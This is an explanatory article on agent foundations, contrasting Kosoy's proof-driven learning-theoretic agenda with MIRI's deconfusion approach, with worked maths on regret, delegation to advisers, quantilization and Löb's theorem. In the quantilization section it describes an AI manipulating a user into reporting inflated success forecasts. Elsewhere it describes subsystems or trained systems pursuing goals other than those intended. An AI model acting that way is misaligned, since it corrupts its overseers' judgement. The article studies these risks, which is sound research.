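# Performance guarantees first or concepts first: two research strategies in agent foundations

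## What are the two strategies, and what problem do they share?

Agent foundations is research into the mathematical and conceptual basis of goal-directed reasoning systems. Its researchers want to understand what an intelligent agent is in enough detail that engineers could build a very capable one and have good reason to expect it to pursue the goals they intended. Getting AI systems to pursue intended goals is the problem of AI alignment. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published its first agenda under the name "agent foundations" in 2014, and from people close to it, including the independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

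Kosoy's strategy is to state how well an agent must perform, prove that some agent can perform that well, and take the design from the proof. MIRI's strategy has been to work on the basic concepts first, because it thinks nobody yet understands them well enough to know what to prove. Both strategies start from dissatisfaction with the same idealised agent.

### Learning from rewards

In the standard model, an *agent* chooses actions, and the *environment* returns an observation and a number, the *reward*, after each action. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history of actions, observations and rewards.

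Take a machine with two buttons, left and right, which pays one coin or nothing at each press. The agent supposes that one button pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, but it does not know which is which. Its *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything, is one half for "left is good" and one half for "right is good". It presses left and gets a coin. That outcome is four times as likely if left is the good button, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of "left is good" from 50% to 80%. A second coin from the left button raises it to 94%. In the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, lightly simplified, an environment $\nu$ with prior weight $w(\nu)$ has the following weight after action $a$ and response $e$:

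$$w(\nu \mid a,e)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e\mid a)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(e\mid a)}$$

Suppose the agent always presses whichever button looks better, and left in a tie. How good is that policy? *Regret* is the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward of the best policy for the environment it is actually in. If $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average in environment $\mu$, then

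$$\text{regret}(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

This agent starts on the left, so the worse case is that the right button is the good one. Even then, it makes only about 2.2 wrong presses on average however long it plays, and each costs it 0.6 of a coin, so its expected regret stays below 1.34 coins. A proved upper limit like this is called a *regret bound*.

The bound depends on an assumption called *realizability*, which says that the true environment $\mu$ is among those the agent takes into account ($w(\mu)>0$). Suppose this assumption fails because the machine pays for left on odd-numbered presses and for right on even-numbered ones. The agent presses left, gets a coin and moves to 80%. It presses left again, gets nothing and falls back to 50%. It then repeats this cycle forever. After 100 presses it has 50 coins, while alternating between left and right would have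 earned 100, and its regret grows without limit.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists endless oscillation among the failures in the unrealizable case, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about causes. Even in this case, a Bayesian's predictions are never much worse than those of any single hypothesis in the prior. Its logarithmic loss exceeds that of a hypothesis $h$ by at most $\log(1/w(h))$, where $w(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$, so a weight of one half gives a bound of one bit. This guarantee covers only predictions. The agent at the alternating machine predicts about as well as either of its two hypotheses, but this doesn't help it.

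### AIXI, the common starting point

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the same kind of agent with the short list of hypotheses replaced by every environment that a computer program could simulate. At step $k$ of a life that ends at step $m$, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

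The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $U$, and the last sum runs over the programs that print exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when given the agent's actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting is the *Solomonoff prior*, a formal version of Occam's razor. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may send back and choose the best action at each step, working back from the last step to the present one. The formula needs no separate rule for exploring, because an experiment that would teach the agent something useful already has a higher expected reward.

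AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). It may still do badly in a particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant find the result fairly trivial, close to a restatement of AIXI's definition. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, objects that we observe only one universe, and that success on average over a huge ensemble does not explain why an agent should succeed in that one. AIXI also cannot have a regret bound over all computable environments, because some contain *traps*, states that the agent can never leave and that reduce its reward at every later step. If button A leads to a trap in one environment and button B leads to one in another, no agent can be sure of low regret in both.

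Kosoy nonetheless calls AIXI the starting point of her agenda because it combines Bayesian updating, Occam's razor and expected utility maximisation. Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, use it as a foil, but they also feel they really know how it works, and would like to understand real-world agents equally well.

### How a real agent differs

AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody could run it. Demski and Garrabrant are not very concerned about that, since a theorist may still learn a good deal from such a model. They are more concerned that AIXI defines intelligence using an agent that is far larger than the world it acts on and outside it. They call such agents *dualistic* and illustrate them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. His counterpart Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means she is part of the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant describe four complications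 she faces.

Emmy has no clean input and output channels. Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pixels, so he can compare presses and pick the best. Emmy has no such function, because her action is just another fact about the world. Only one of her options ever happens, so it is unclear what it means to say that another would have gone worse. Such a statement, about an action the agent may not in fact take, is a *counterfactual*. If the world also contains a second robot with the same code and memories, it is unclear whether Emmy should reason as though she were deciding for both.

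Emmy is also smaller than the world. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is, and she would need many such models to do what AIXI does. Realizability therefore normally fails for her, as it does with the alternating machine, where the truth is not among the hypotheses considered.

Unlike Alexei, who never has to think about himself, Emmy can reason about her own workings and improve them. She then has to judge, with her present, lesser abilities, whether a smarter Emmy will still want what she wants now. She is also made of parts, of the same stuff as everything around her, and those parts may have conflicting goals. An agent with some large aim might set up a subsystem to make money, and the subsystem might then pursue money at the expense of that aim. A sufficiently broad search for good plans could produce such a subsystem by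 accident.

Demski and Garrabrant derive a research topic from each of the four complications: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. But they warn against treating the four as separate. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may also contain copies of her, which would leave her without well-defined input and output channels.

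Kosoy's list of AIXI's problems covers much of the same ground in different terms. It includes the limits on computing power, the lack of guarantees for particular environments, and non-realizability. She adds that AIXI can value only what it observes, whereas a person may care how many people suffer from malaria without ever seeing them. Another problem is "Cartesian privilege", meaning that AIXI judges a hypothesis simple if it gives a short description of the agent's own inputs and outputs, while physicists look for short equations about particles and fields. She cites earlier work by Demski and Garrabrant on this point. She also wants a theory for identifying which systems in the world are agents and what their goals are.

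Parts of the problem already have mathematical solutions. Meulemans and colleagues define agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. They prove that a class of hypotheses can be rich enough to include universes containing agents that reason with that same class. But the class also includes every computable universe, so although such an agent can reason about itself, it is still not small.

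### Two ways to proceed

Kosoy starts with a *desideratum*, a statement of what a good agent must achieve, before asking how the agent works inside. This is typically a regret bound over some broad class of environments. She then looks for an algorithm that provably meets it. If no algorithm can, as when the class includes all computable environments, the desideratum was wrong and has to change. Where the reward represents what the designers want, a regret bound already gives some assurance of alignment. She set out this programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018 and revised it in 2023. She draws on cryptography to argue for it: a proof reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether the model's assumptions hold, which people can check. A provably secure protocol can still be broken if a user picks a password that is easy to guess. She thinks experiments alone are not enough,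 because without a theory it is hard to tell whether their results carry over to new scales and architectures.

MIRI's strategy is called *deconfusion*. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he could not think about it clearly, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because later mathematicians had supplied the concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for notions such as optimization and alignment. Soares stated that solving problems about embedded agents would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe system, but was meant to help whoever eventually builds one see the problem clearly. MIRI has since changed course, but the argument for deconfusion does not depend on the institute's plans.

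The labels "desiderata-first" and "deconfusion" come from separate discussions, and neither was coined in opposition to the other. "Desiderata-first" is alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's phrase. He used it to explain Kosoy's work to newcomers and contrasted it with an "algorithms-first" approach, which starts from a plausible algorithm and asks how to make it safe. (Kosoy had herself written in 2018 of starting from desiderata and axiomatic definitions rather than specific algorithms.) "Deconfusion" is MIRI's word. Soares introduced it with a remark by Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, that without the concept most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as inane, and he contrasted it with work on making current systems score better on measures of robustness. Contrasting the two strategies with each other therefore combines one side of Byrnes's contrast with one side of Soares's.

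The two strategies also overlap a good deal. MIRI has supported Kosoy's research, and Demski and Byrnes both read her 2023 article in draft. One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* used to send people to "Embedded Agency" for the motivating questions and now recommends Kosoy's article as well. The same commenter had written a mostly critical review of part of her programme. Both sides also use proofs. Soares counts logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, among the successes of deconfusion. Kosoy expects her theory to help even people who never calculate anything with it, much as the concepts of heat and work help someone who is only talking about engines.

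The two strategies differ in how they explain Emmy's troubles. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the failure to treat an AI as part of its environment is closely related to non-realizability. She said the same of self-reflection, since an agent that tries to model itself perfectly falls into an infinite loop. On this view, the puzzles are largely one problem in the theory of learning, and a strong enough theorem about agents that cannot fully model their world would explain much of what is puzzling about them. Demski and Garrabrant hold that embedded agents must solve several problems "different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. These positions do not directly contradict each other, because Kosoy does not propose to keep ordinary Bayesian updating. Her framework, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis leave parts of the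 world undescribed. But the positions lead to different work. Researchers can start with the theory of learning if a good enough theory will answer the conceptual puzzles along the way. Otherwise, they need to understand the puzzles first to know which theorem is worth proving.

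## How does a performance guarantee lead to an agent design?

Kosoy starts by choosing a desideratum, a performance guarantee that nobody has yet proved for any agent. She looks for assumptions about the world under which some agent could meet it, then constructs an algorithm and proves that it does. The first assumptions are normally far too strong, so she then weakens them and checks whether the theorem still holds. In 2018 she described this as successive approximation, starting from a grossly oversimplified model that still captures some key part of the problem.

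Kosoy wrote in 2018 that any particular algorithm is mostly a tool for proving that some agent can satisfy the guarantee, and that she would readily discard it. She first asks whether the agent could learn enough from its observations with unlimited computing power. Next she wants an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of hypotheses, and only after that one that can handle a realistic hypothesis class. The last step is very large because realistic classes can contain so many hypotheses. For example, there are more than $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so an algorithm that treats each as a separate hypothesis is impractical even if its running time is only proportional to their number.

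### Why start from a proof?

Kosoy argued for rigour in 2018 partly because the first very capable AI might either work or fail irreversibly, leaving its designers little experience against which to check their assumptions. She also thinks the stakes call for as reliable a solution as time allows, and competition from less careful projects may limit that time. She does not expect the whole design to be rigorous. Some numbers would have to be estimated from studies of brains, evolution and weaker AI systems, with cautious error margins. Engineers could also add heuristics, as long as their failure would leave the AI weak rather than misaligned.

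Kosoy compares the kind of proof she wants to proofs in cryptography. Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could break a code could also solve some mathematical problem, rather than proving outright that nobody can break it. They then rely on the evidence that the problem is hard. Kosoy wants alignment to rest on assumptions of the same quality, either proved or as well supported as the leading conjectures of computational complexity theory.

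The comparison is weaker where the assumptions concern people. Mathematicians can try to prove or disprove a conjecture about computation, but mathematics alone can't settle whether a human supervisor ever makes an irreversible mistake. Kosoy's answer is to draw on other sciences. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, when asked what evidence would convince her that an AI was aligned, she named a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with its modelling assumptions tested by computational experiments and checked against fields such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

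In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. On this definition, a regret bound is a useful desideratum because the designer can work out from it which facts an agent can learn and how long it will need. If an AI is supposed to learn human values, for example, somebody has to check that it will receive enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. Kosoy also thinks that such guarantees must exist in some form, because people can design rockets even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions. This hints at some general reason why intelligent agents succeed in worlds they were not selected for.

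She goes further and argues that every fundamental question about agency bears on alignment. If researchers do not understand some aspect of agency, any AI they build will either lack it or have it. An AI that lacks it is probably not capable enough to protect humanity from other, unaligned AI. If the AI has it, its designers do not know why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and an unexplained phenomenon is likely to make them miss. This explains why Kosoy does not try to connect each theorem to a particular danger. But the argument assumes that the aim is an AI powerful enough to protect humanity, and someone who wants a narrower system could accept that it lacks some aspect of agency. The argument also gives no reason to study one question before another; that order comes from seeing which guarantees fail.

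### When no agent can meet the guarantee

A little arithmetic turns the example of the two trap buttons into a proof. The agent's first move decides everything. In world 1, action A leads to a state that pays 0 at every later step, and action B leads to one that pays 1 at every later step. In world 2 it is the other way round. Over $T$ paid steps, an agent that chooses A with probability $p$ has

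$$\text{regret in world 1}=pT,\qquad \text{regret in world 2}=(1-p)T.$$

The agent's expected losses in the two worlds add up to $T$, so for any agent the larger is at least $T/2$. Choosing by coin toss achieves this minimum. After 1,000 steps, the expected loss is therefore at least 500 coins in one of the two worlds. The agent learns which world it is in as soon as it moves, but by then it can't use the knowledge.

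The result depends on how the theorist divides the agent's uncertainty. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that the trap disappears if a fair coin flip inside a single world decides which action earns coins. No policy can then earn more than $T/2$ coins in expectation, so every policy is optimal and regret is zero. Yet the agent's prospects are exactly the same as if it thought the two original worlds equally likely. Regret measures only what the agent could have gained by knowing which hypothesis was true, and the coin-flip version has only one hypothesis. Kosoy admitted that this question needs a lot more thought.

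In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes two ways researchers usually got around traps. One was to assume that the environment contains none. The other was to divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or judge the agent in each episode only by what was still possible when it began. If the agent is judged this way, a robot that drives off a cliff in episode 3 incurs no regret in episode 4 for being at the bottom. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret of this kind over a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. That would be unacceptable in a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless the algorithm could learn in a reliable simulation.

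The researcher Jessica Taylor suggested a different response in a 2018 discussion of the agenda with Kosoy. She would give up on guaranteeing success across a broad class of worlds and build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior. Learning theory might help people choose the prior, but she did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with decisions about civilization. Kosoy replied that agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. For example, an agent that thinks lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to hell will never lift the arm, and so will never learn otherwise. Taylor came to agree that the existence of a simple prior that works well in our universe needs an explanation, though she thought evolution could have found one by trying many.

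So the guarantee has to change, but the failure doesn't show how. A theorist can rule out some worlds, give the agent more information, or weaken the guarantee.

### A world that is simple but slow to learn

Ruling out traps does not rescue the most natural guarantee. Suppose the agent can always get from any state to any other. One might then hope that simple worlds are quick to learn. Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest description of the world, and $D$ its diameter, meaning the largest number of steps that an agent who knows the world needs to get from one state to another. The hoped-for bound is

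$$\text{regret}\le C\,K^{\alpha}D^{\beta}T^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma<1,$$

where $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With such a bound, an agent's average loss per step would shrink towards zero, and would shrink soon if the world was simple and compact.

A password game in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows that no such bound is possible. The agent types binary digits into a terminal, and the password has $n$ digits. If the agent enters the password, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays there. If it enters a wrong string, it goes back to the beginning. There are no other rewards, and the agent gets no hint when a wrong string is close to the password.

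With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 passwords. An agent that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million key presses, while someone who knows the password needs 20. But describing the world takes only a few fixed rules and 20 more bits, and the world's diameter is below 40. A 21st digit makes the description about one bit longer and doubles the number of attempts.

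Suppose the agent has $T=n2^{n-1}$ steps, enough to try half the passwords. It has at best an even chance of finding the right one in that time, so its regret averaged over all passwords is at least $T/2-n$. Both $K$ and $D$ grow roughly in proportion to $n$, so the hoped-for bound would require $T^{1-\gamma}$ to grow no faster than some power of $n$. This is a contradiction, because $T$ grows exponentially in $n$.

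This failure differs from the trap because the agent can always try again, and for any one password its regret eventually stops growing. But that can take a very long time, even in a world with a very short description.

Kosoy thinks the fault lies with the guarantee rather than the agent, because no method of reasoning can infer a random password. She proposes to repair the guarantee using *sophistication*, a notion from algorithmic statistics that splits a short description into a program, which holds the structure, and an input that is effectively random. In the password game, the rules would go into the program and the digits into the input. A bound could then require the agent to learn the structure quickly and allow more time for the random part. She hopes this will work but has not proved it. Ronca and De Giacomo dealt with password games by assuming that an agent acting at random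 has a good chance of reaching every state. Kosoy considers that condition too narrow as a general solution. It excludes a 20-digit password, which an agent typing at random would almost never get right.

A third obstacle, non-realizability, would remain even if both repairs succeeded. Progress on it has also started from simplified cases. In a master's thesis, for example, Kosoy proved regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of a standard bandit problem, where the agent's actions have no lasting effect on the world.

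### Letting the agent ask for help

No agent can avoid traps without some prior knowledge of them. People have that knowledge for any task they can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* therefore gives the agent an extra action in every round that hands the decision to a human adviser. The adviser acts in the agent's place, and the agent observes both what the adviser did and what happened next. Other researchers had studied agents that ask for help since the 1990s, and Kosoy contributed a regret bound.

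The bound requires the adviser to be what she calls *ε-sane*, which means that the adviser never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and in every state has a probability greater than $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. The adviser must be perfectly safe but needs very little skill. For example, an adviser who presses one of ten harmless buttons at random is ε-sane for any $\epsilon$ below one tenth. An agent that always delegated to such an adviser would avoid every trap but might still collect far less reward than the best policy, so the agent has to do better than its adviser.

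The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each one describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The agent divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and begins to follow the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This part is a standard method called posterior sampling.

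Kosoy adds a check before every action. The agent delegates to the adviser if, under any hypothesis still on its list, the adviser would never take that action in the current state. After every round, the agent updates its probabilities and removes hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

The two worlds with the fatal first move show how this works. A sane adviser always chooses B in world 1 and A in world 2. Suppose the agent is in world 1 but draws world 2. Action A is best in world 2, but an adviser in world 1 would never choose it, so the agent delegates. The adviser chooses B, so the agent rules out world 2. B also takes the agent to the state that gives a reward of 1 forever, so delegating once reduces its regret from $T/2$ to zero.

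The general proof follows the same lines. If an action passes the check, then under every hypothesis on the list, the adviser sometimes takes it. Sane advisers never enter traps, so the action is safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list. The agent may remove the true hypothesis by bad luck, and the bound allows for this. If an action fails the check, the agent is likely to learn something by delegating. The adviser takes this action with probability above $\epsilon$ under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never takes it under some other hypothesis on the list. The adviser's choice helps the agent distinguish the two, so the agent cannot keep needing help at the same rate forever.

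Let $\gamma$ now stand for the discount factor, which makes a reward one round later worth $\gamma$ times as much. Roughly speaking, the agent plans $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. Once that horizon is long enough, its regret, as a share of the most it could possibly collect, is less than

$$C\left[N^{6}\ln N\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4}.$$

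Here $C$ is a fixed constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how much value a recoverable mistake can lose. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on the share of value lost falls by half, though the total loss may still rise eightfold. The number of delegations only about doubles, so the adviser handles a smaller share of the rounds.

The formula also shows where the guarantee is weak. Because of the factor $N^6$, an agent with ten times as many hypotheses needs a horizon more than a million times longer to get the same bound. The bound depends much less on the adviser's skill. If the adviser finds the best action once in a thousand rounds instead of once in a hundred, a horizon ten times longer is enough. The bound is only an upper limit, and Kosoy expects that other kinds of bound are possible, for example in terms of the number of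 states. As it stands, the theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to fix the agent's settings in advance to suit its horizon.

The assumptions about people are harder to relax. The adviser must be safe in every state, including states created by the agent that no human has encountered before. The adviser must also be ready to act in any round, however fast the rounds go by. An action must have the same effect whether the agent or the adviser takes it, but a human adviser will at least remember having acted. Every hypothesis includes a description of the adviser, so one hypothesis on the list must contain an accurate model of that person.

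Taylor objected to the assumption that the adviser would act safely in unfamiliar states. She argued that an adviser who does not understand nuclear reactors cannot be relied on to take over sensibly when the AI is halfway through building one. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem, because an adviser might act sanely when left alone and still be unable to continue somebody else's plan. She suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning. The AI would learn to act as the adviser does, so it would also record its reasons, and it would not build a reactor without writing an explanation that the adviser could follow. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring transparency. Kosoy replied that transparency would then follow from the learning method, so designers would not have to add it separately. She said that the idea still needed a formal analysis.

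Another question is how the adviser learned about traps. Children rely on their parents, but humanity as a whole has had no adviser. Kosoy speculated in 2018 that humanity has survived largely because it is hard for one person or a small group to ruin everything, and noted that this is not encouraging about AI. Taylor answered that people used foresight rather than trial and error to deal with ozone-damaging gases and, so far, to avoid nuclear war.

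A later idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* requires less initial knowledge. The agent starts with a few actions that it knows to be safe and uses them to discover more safe actions, which it can use to discover still more. The theorist compares the agent only with the best policy that uses actions discoverable in this way, so the agent is not penalized for missing an excellent action if it had no safe way to discover that the action was safe.

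### Doing no worse than the human

Real people occasionally make irreversible mistakes, so one obvious assumption to weaken is that the adviser is perfectly safe. Another is that the agent can see its reward. Kosoy had already studied agents that must infer what the adviser wants from the adviser's actions, but the proof then required the adviser's most likely action to be the best one at every step, which is a strong assumption. If someone declines to play chess against Garry Kasparov for $100, an AI that could beat him cannot tell whether the person expects to lose, dislikes chess or does not want the money.

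A later proposal, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, relaxes both assumptions. It is meant to satisfy the *Hippocratic principle* that the AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy motivates the principle by imagining someone who already has such an AI and could either run it or keep thinking about other designs. Because the AI satisfies the principle, running it is at least as good from that person's point of view.

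An AI that immediately handed control back to the user would satisfy the principle but be useless. Kosoy therefore asks for the AI that achieves the most among those that satisfy it. She measures achievement by having the user report a forecast of the future, the "timeline", which includes an estimate of the probability of eventual success. The AI plans for a limited period, which she calls a manoeuvre, and tries to raise the estimate the user will give at the end. If the user now puts the chance of success at 40%, a plan that would honestly raise it to 45% is good. But a plan that deceives or manipulates the user into reporting 99% would score even better, and an AI that searched every possible plan for the highest score would probably find one.

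*Quantilization*, which Taylor devised, limits how hard the AI searches. Instead of taking the best option available, it picks at random from some top fraction $\phi$ of the options. In Kosoy's design the options are the things that the user might have done anyway, weighted by how likely the user was to do them. If the user's own behaviour leads to disaster with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

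$$P(\text{disaster under the AI})\le\frac{\epsilon}{\phi}.$$

When the AI picks from the top fifth of the distribution, no plan can become more than five times as likely as it was before. So if the user has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour, the AI has at most a 5% chance.

Drawing five plans from the user's distribution and carrying out the highest-scoring one gives the same limit. The chosen plan's risk cannot exceed the sum of the five plans' risks, which is at most 5% on average. The actual risk can come close to this limit. Suppose 1% of plans are certain to end in disaster and always score highest because they corrupt the user's judgement. The AI then picks a disastrous plan whenever at least one is among the five, which happens with probability $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. If it drew a thousand plans instead, it would almost certainly pick a disastrous one.

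In return, the user gets the best of five plans, which on average ranks above 83% of what the user would have done. But the limit on disaster does not by itself establish the Hippocratic principle, because it allows the risk to rise from 1% to 5%. If the risk does rise that far, and a disaster rules out success, the AI has to make success about 4% more likely in the cases without a disaster to match the user's overall chance of success without the AI. For example, a user with a 50% chance of success in those cases would need at least 52.1% with the AI.

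Risk also accumulates over the length of the manoeuvre. A person with an independent 1% chance of disaster each hour has a 21% chance over a day. If an AI chose the best of five plans each hour and ran the full 5% risk each time, its chance over a day would be 71%. The method therefore needs users whose risk is tiny. If the user's risk is one in a million per hour, it is about 0.9% over a year, and the AI's is at most 4.4%.

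Kosoy agreed in discussion that the AI is restricted to roughly what the user might have done, and said that safety requires this restriction. Even if the user could take any action, some sequences of actions are so unlikely that the AI would never choose them. But she stressed that quantilization only shows that some policy can meet the constraint. An AI that maximizes expected utility subject to the Hippocratic principle might find a better one, for instance by using the assumption that the user is roughly rational. Quantilization is worth using only if a useful plan takes much less searching to find than a corrupting one. That is an assumption about how easily people can be manipulated, and the $\epsilon/\phi$ formula does not support it.

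The proof therefore assumes that the user seldom causes a disaster over a short period, and that the AI can predict what the user would do. Both assumptions are more plausible than an adviser who never makes an irreversible mistake. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy is pessimistic about designs that rely on *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because she does not find the concept natural. But she thinks some weak versions may be feasible, and gives the Hippocratic principle as an example. The principle's standard is the user's own beliefs, so if the user is wrong about what would make the future go well, the AI can satisfy the principle perfectly and still make things worse.

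## What does it mean to clarify a concept before formalizing it?

A performance guarantee relies on notions such as "action", "environment" and "the best the agent could have done". MIRI's researchers doubted that these notions were clear enough to build on. In 2018, Nate Soares argued for deconfusion, drawing largely on the history of mathematics and physics.

If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor cleared this up in the nineteenth century by defining two collections as the same size when their members can be paired off with none left over. Suppose eight new items are put in front of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The new items pair with 1 to 8, each old number $n$ pairs with $n+8$, and nothing is left over, so "8 plus infinity is infinity" is true in a precise sense. But "infinity minus infinity" has no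 single value. Removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves only eight. The subtraction that led to 8 = 0 is therefore not allowed.

Soares could learn these concepts without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, and he concludes that one person can pass deconfusion on to another. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it, and reduced it to three lines, by Soares's count. Similarly, Archimedes could do useful work in calculus long before it could be taught.

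Each of these stories ends with a mathematical theory. Soares says that formalizing Faraday's and Archimedes' intuitions let their fields grow quickly, so he is not offering clear thinking as a substitute for formal work. Because all the stories are successes, they show that a muddled idea can conceal a good theory, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Why "optimization" and "aiming" seem too vague

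Soares expects that very capable AI would apply enormous optimization power to real problems, and that the greater this power is, the more precisely people will have to aim it. He suspects that today's concepts are too unclear to support that precision. Part of his evidence is that if someone pressed him to explain what he means by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

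Soares also gives a more concrete example. Nobody needs to worry that Deep Blue, which played chess, or AlphaGo, which played Go, will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, partly because neither reasons about the real world. Some alignment problems seem to arise only in systems that do. But it is unclear what "reasoning about the real world" means. It can't require a system to include the true laws of physics among the possibilities it considers, because ancient humans reasoned about the world without any idea that such laws existed. Perhaps it requires an internal model that is a small representation of the whole of reality, but that doesn't explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard doesn't. Soares has no answer, and he thinks the questions themselves are probably confused. An engineer would need an answer to guarantee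 that a system reasons only about its assigned task.

However, developers could build the system without an answer. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting genomes for reproduction, without any model of the process, and humans pursue goals that are only correlated with reproduction, as their use of birth control shows. Soares fears that AI developers could repeat this with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and end up with a capable system whose goals differ from the ones they trained it for.

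The argument is weaker than the examples suggest. Steam engines worked long before anyone had a satisfactory concept of energy, so a vague concept need not stop engineers. But the engineers who built them could learn from boilers that burst. Soares wants researchers to already know how to aim the first highly capable optimizers, which leaves much less room for that kind of learning.

### The five-and-ten problem

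Demski and Garrabrant illustrate one confusion with a problem that looks trivial. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own source code and that of its very small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

Write $A$ for the agent's choice and $U$ for what the universe pays. The agent spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form

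$$(A=5\rightarrow U=x)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\rightarrow U=y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks like a reasonable design, since taking the $5 should be worth more only if something very odd is going on.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove that *if* there is a proof of some statement, *then* the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. In symbols, with $\vdash$ for "the system proves" and $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of $\varphi$":

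$$\text{if }\ \vdash \Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\quad\text{then}\ \vdash\varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove. This is surprising, because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove it for every statement. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that when $\varphi$ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent.

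The standard proof uses a self-referring sentence $\psi$ that means "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$". Suppose $\psi$ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\psi$ is provable. Combining this with $\psi$ gives a proof of $\varphi$. The theorem assumes that if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true, so if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$. This is what $\psi$ means, so the system has proved $\psi$, and therefore also $\varphi$.

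One more piece of logic is needed. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so any "if" statement that starts from a falsehood counts as true. Now let $\varphi$ be the absurd statement that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays nothing:

$$(A=5\rightarrow U=5)\ \text{and}\ (A=10\rightarrow U=0).$$

1. Suppose there is a proof of $\varphi$ short enough for the agent to find.
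2. The agent's search then succeeds, and the agent takes the $5.
3. So $A=5$ and $U=5$, which makes the first half of $\varphi$ true. Since $A=10$ is false, the second half is true as well.
4. A proof of $\varphi$ would therefore make $\varphi$ true, and the system can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $\varphi$. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

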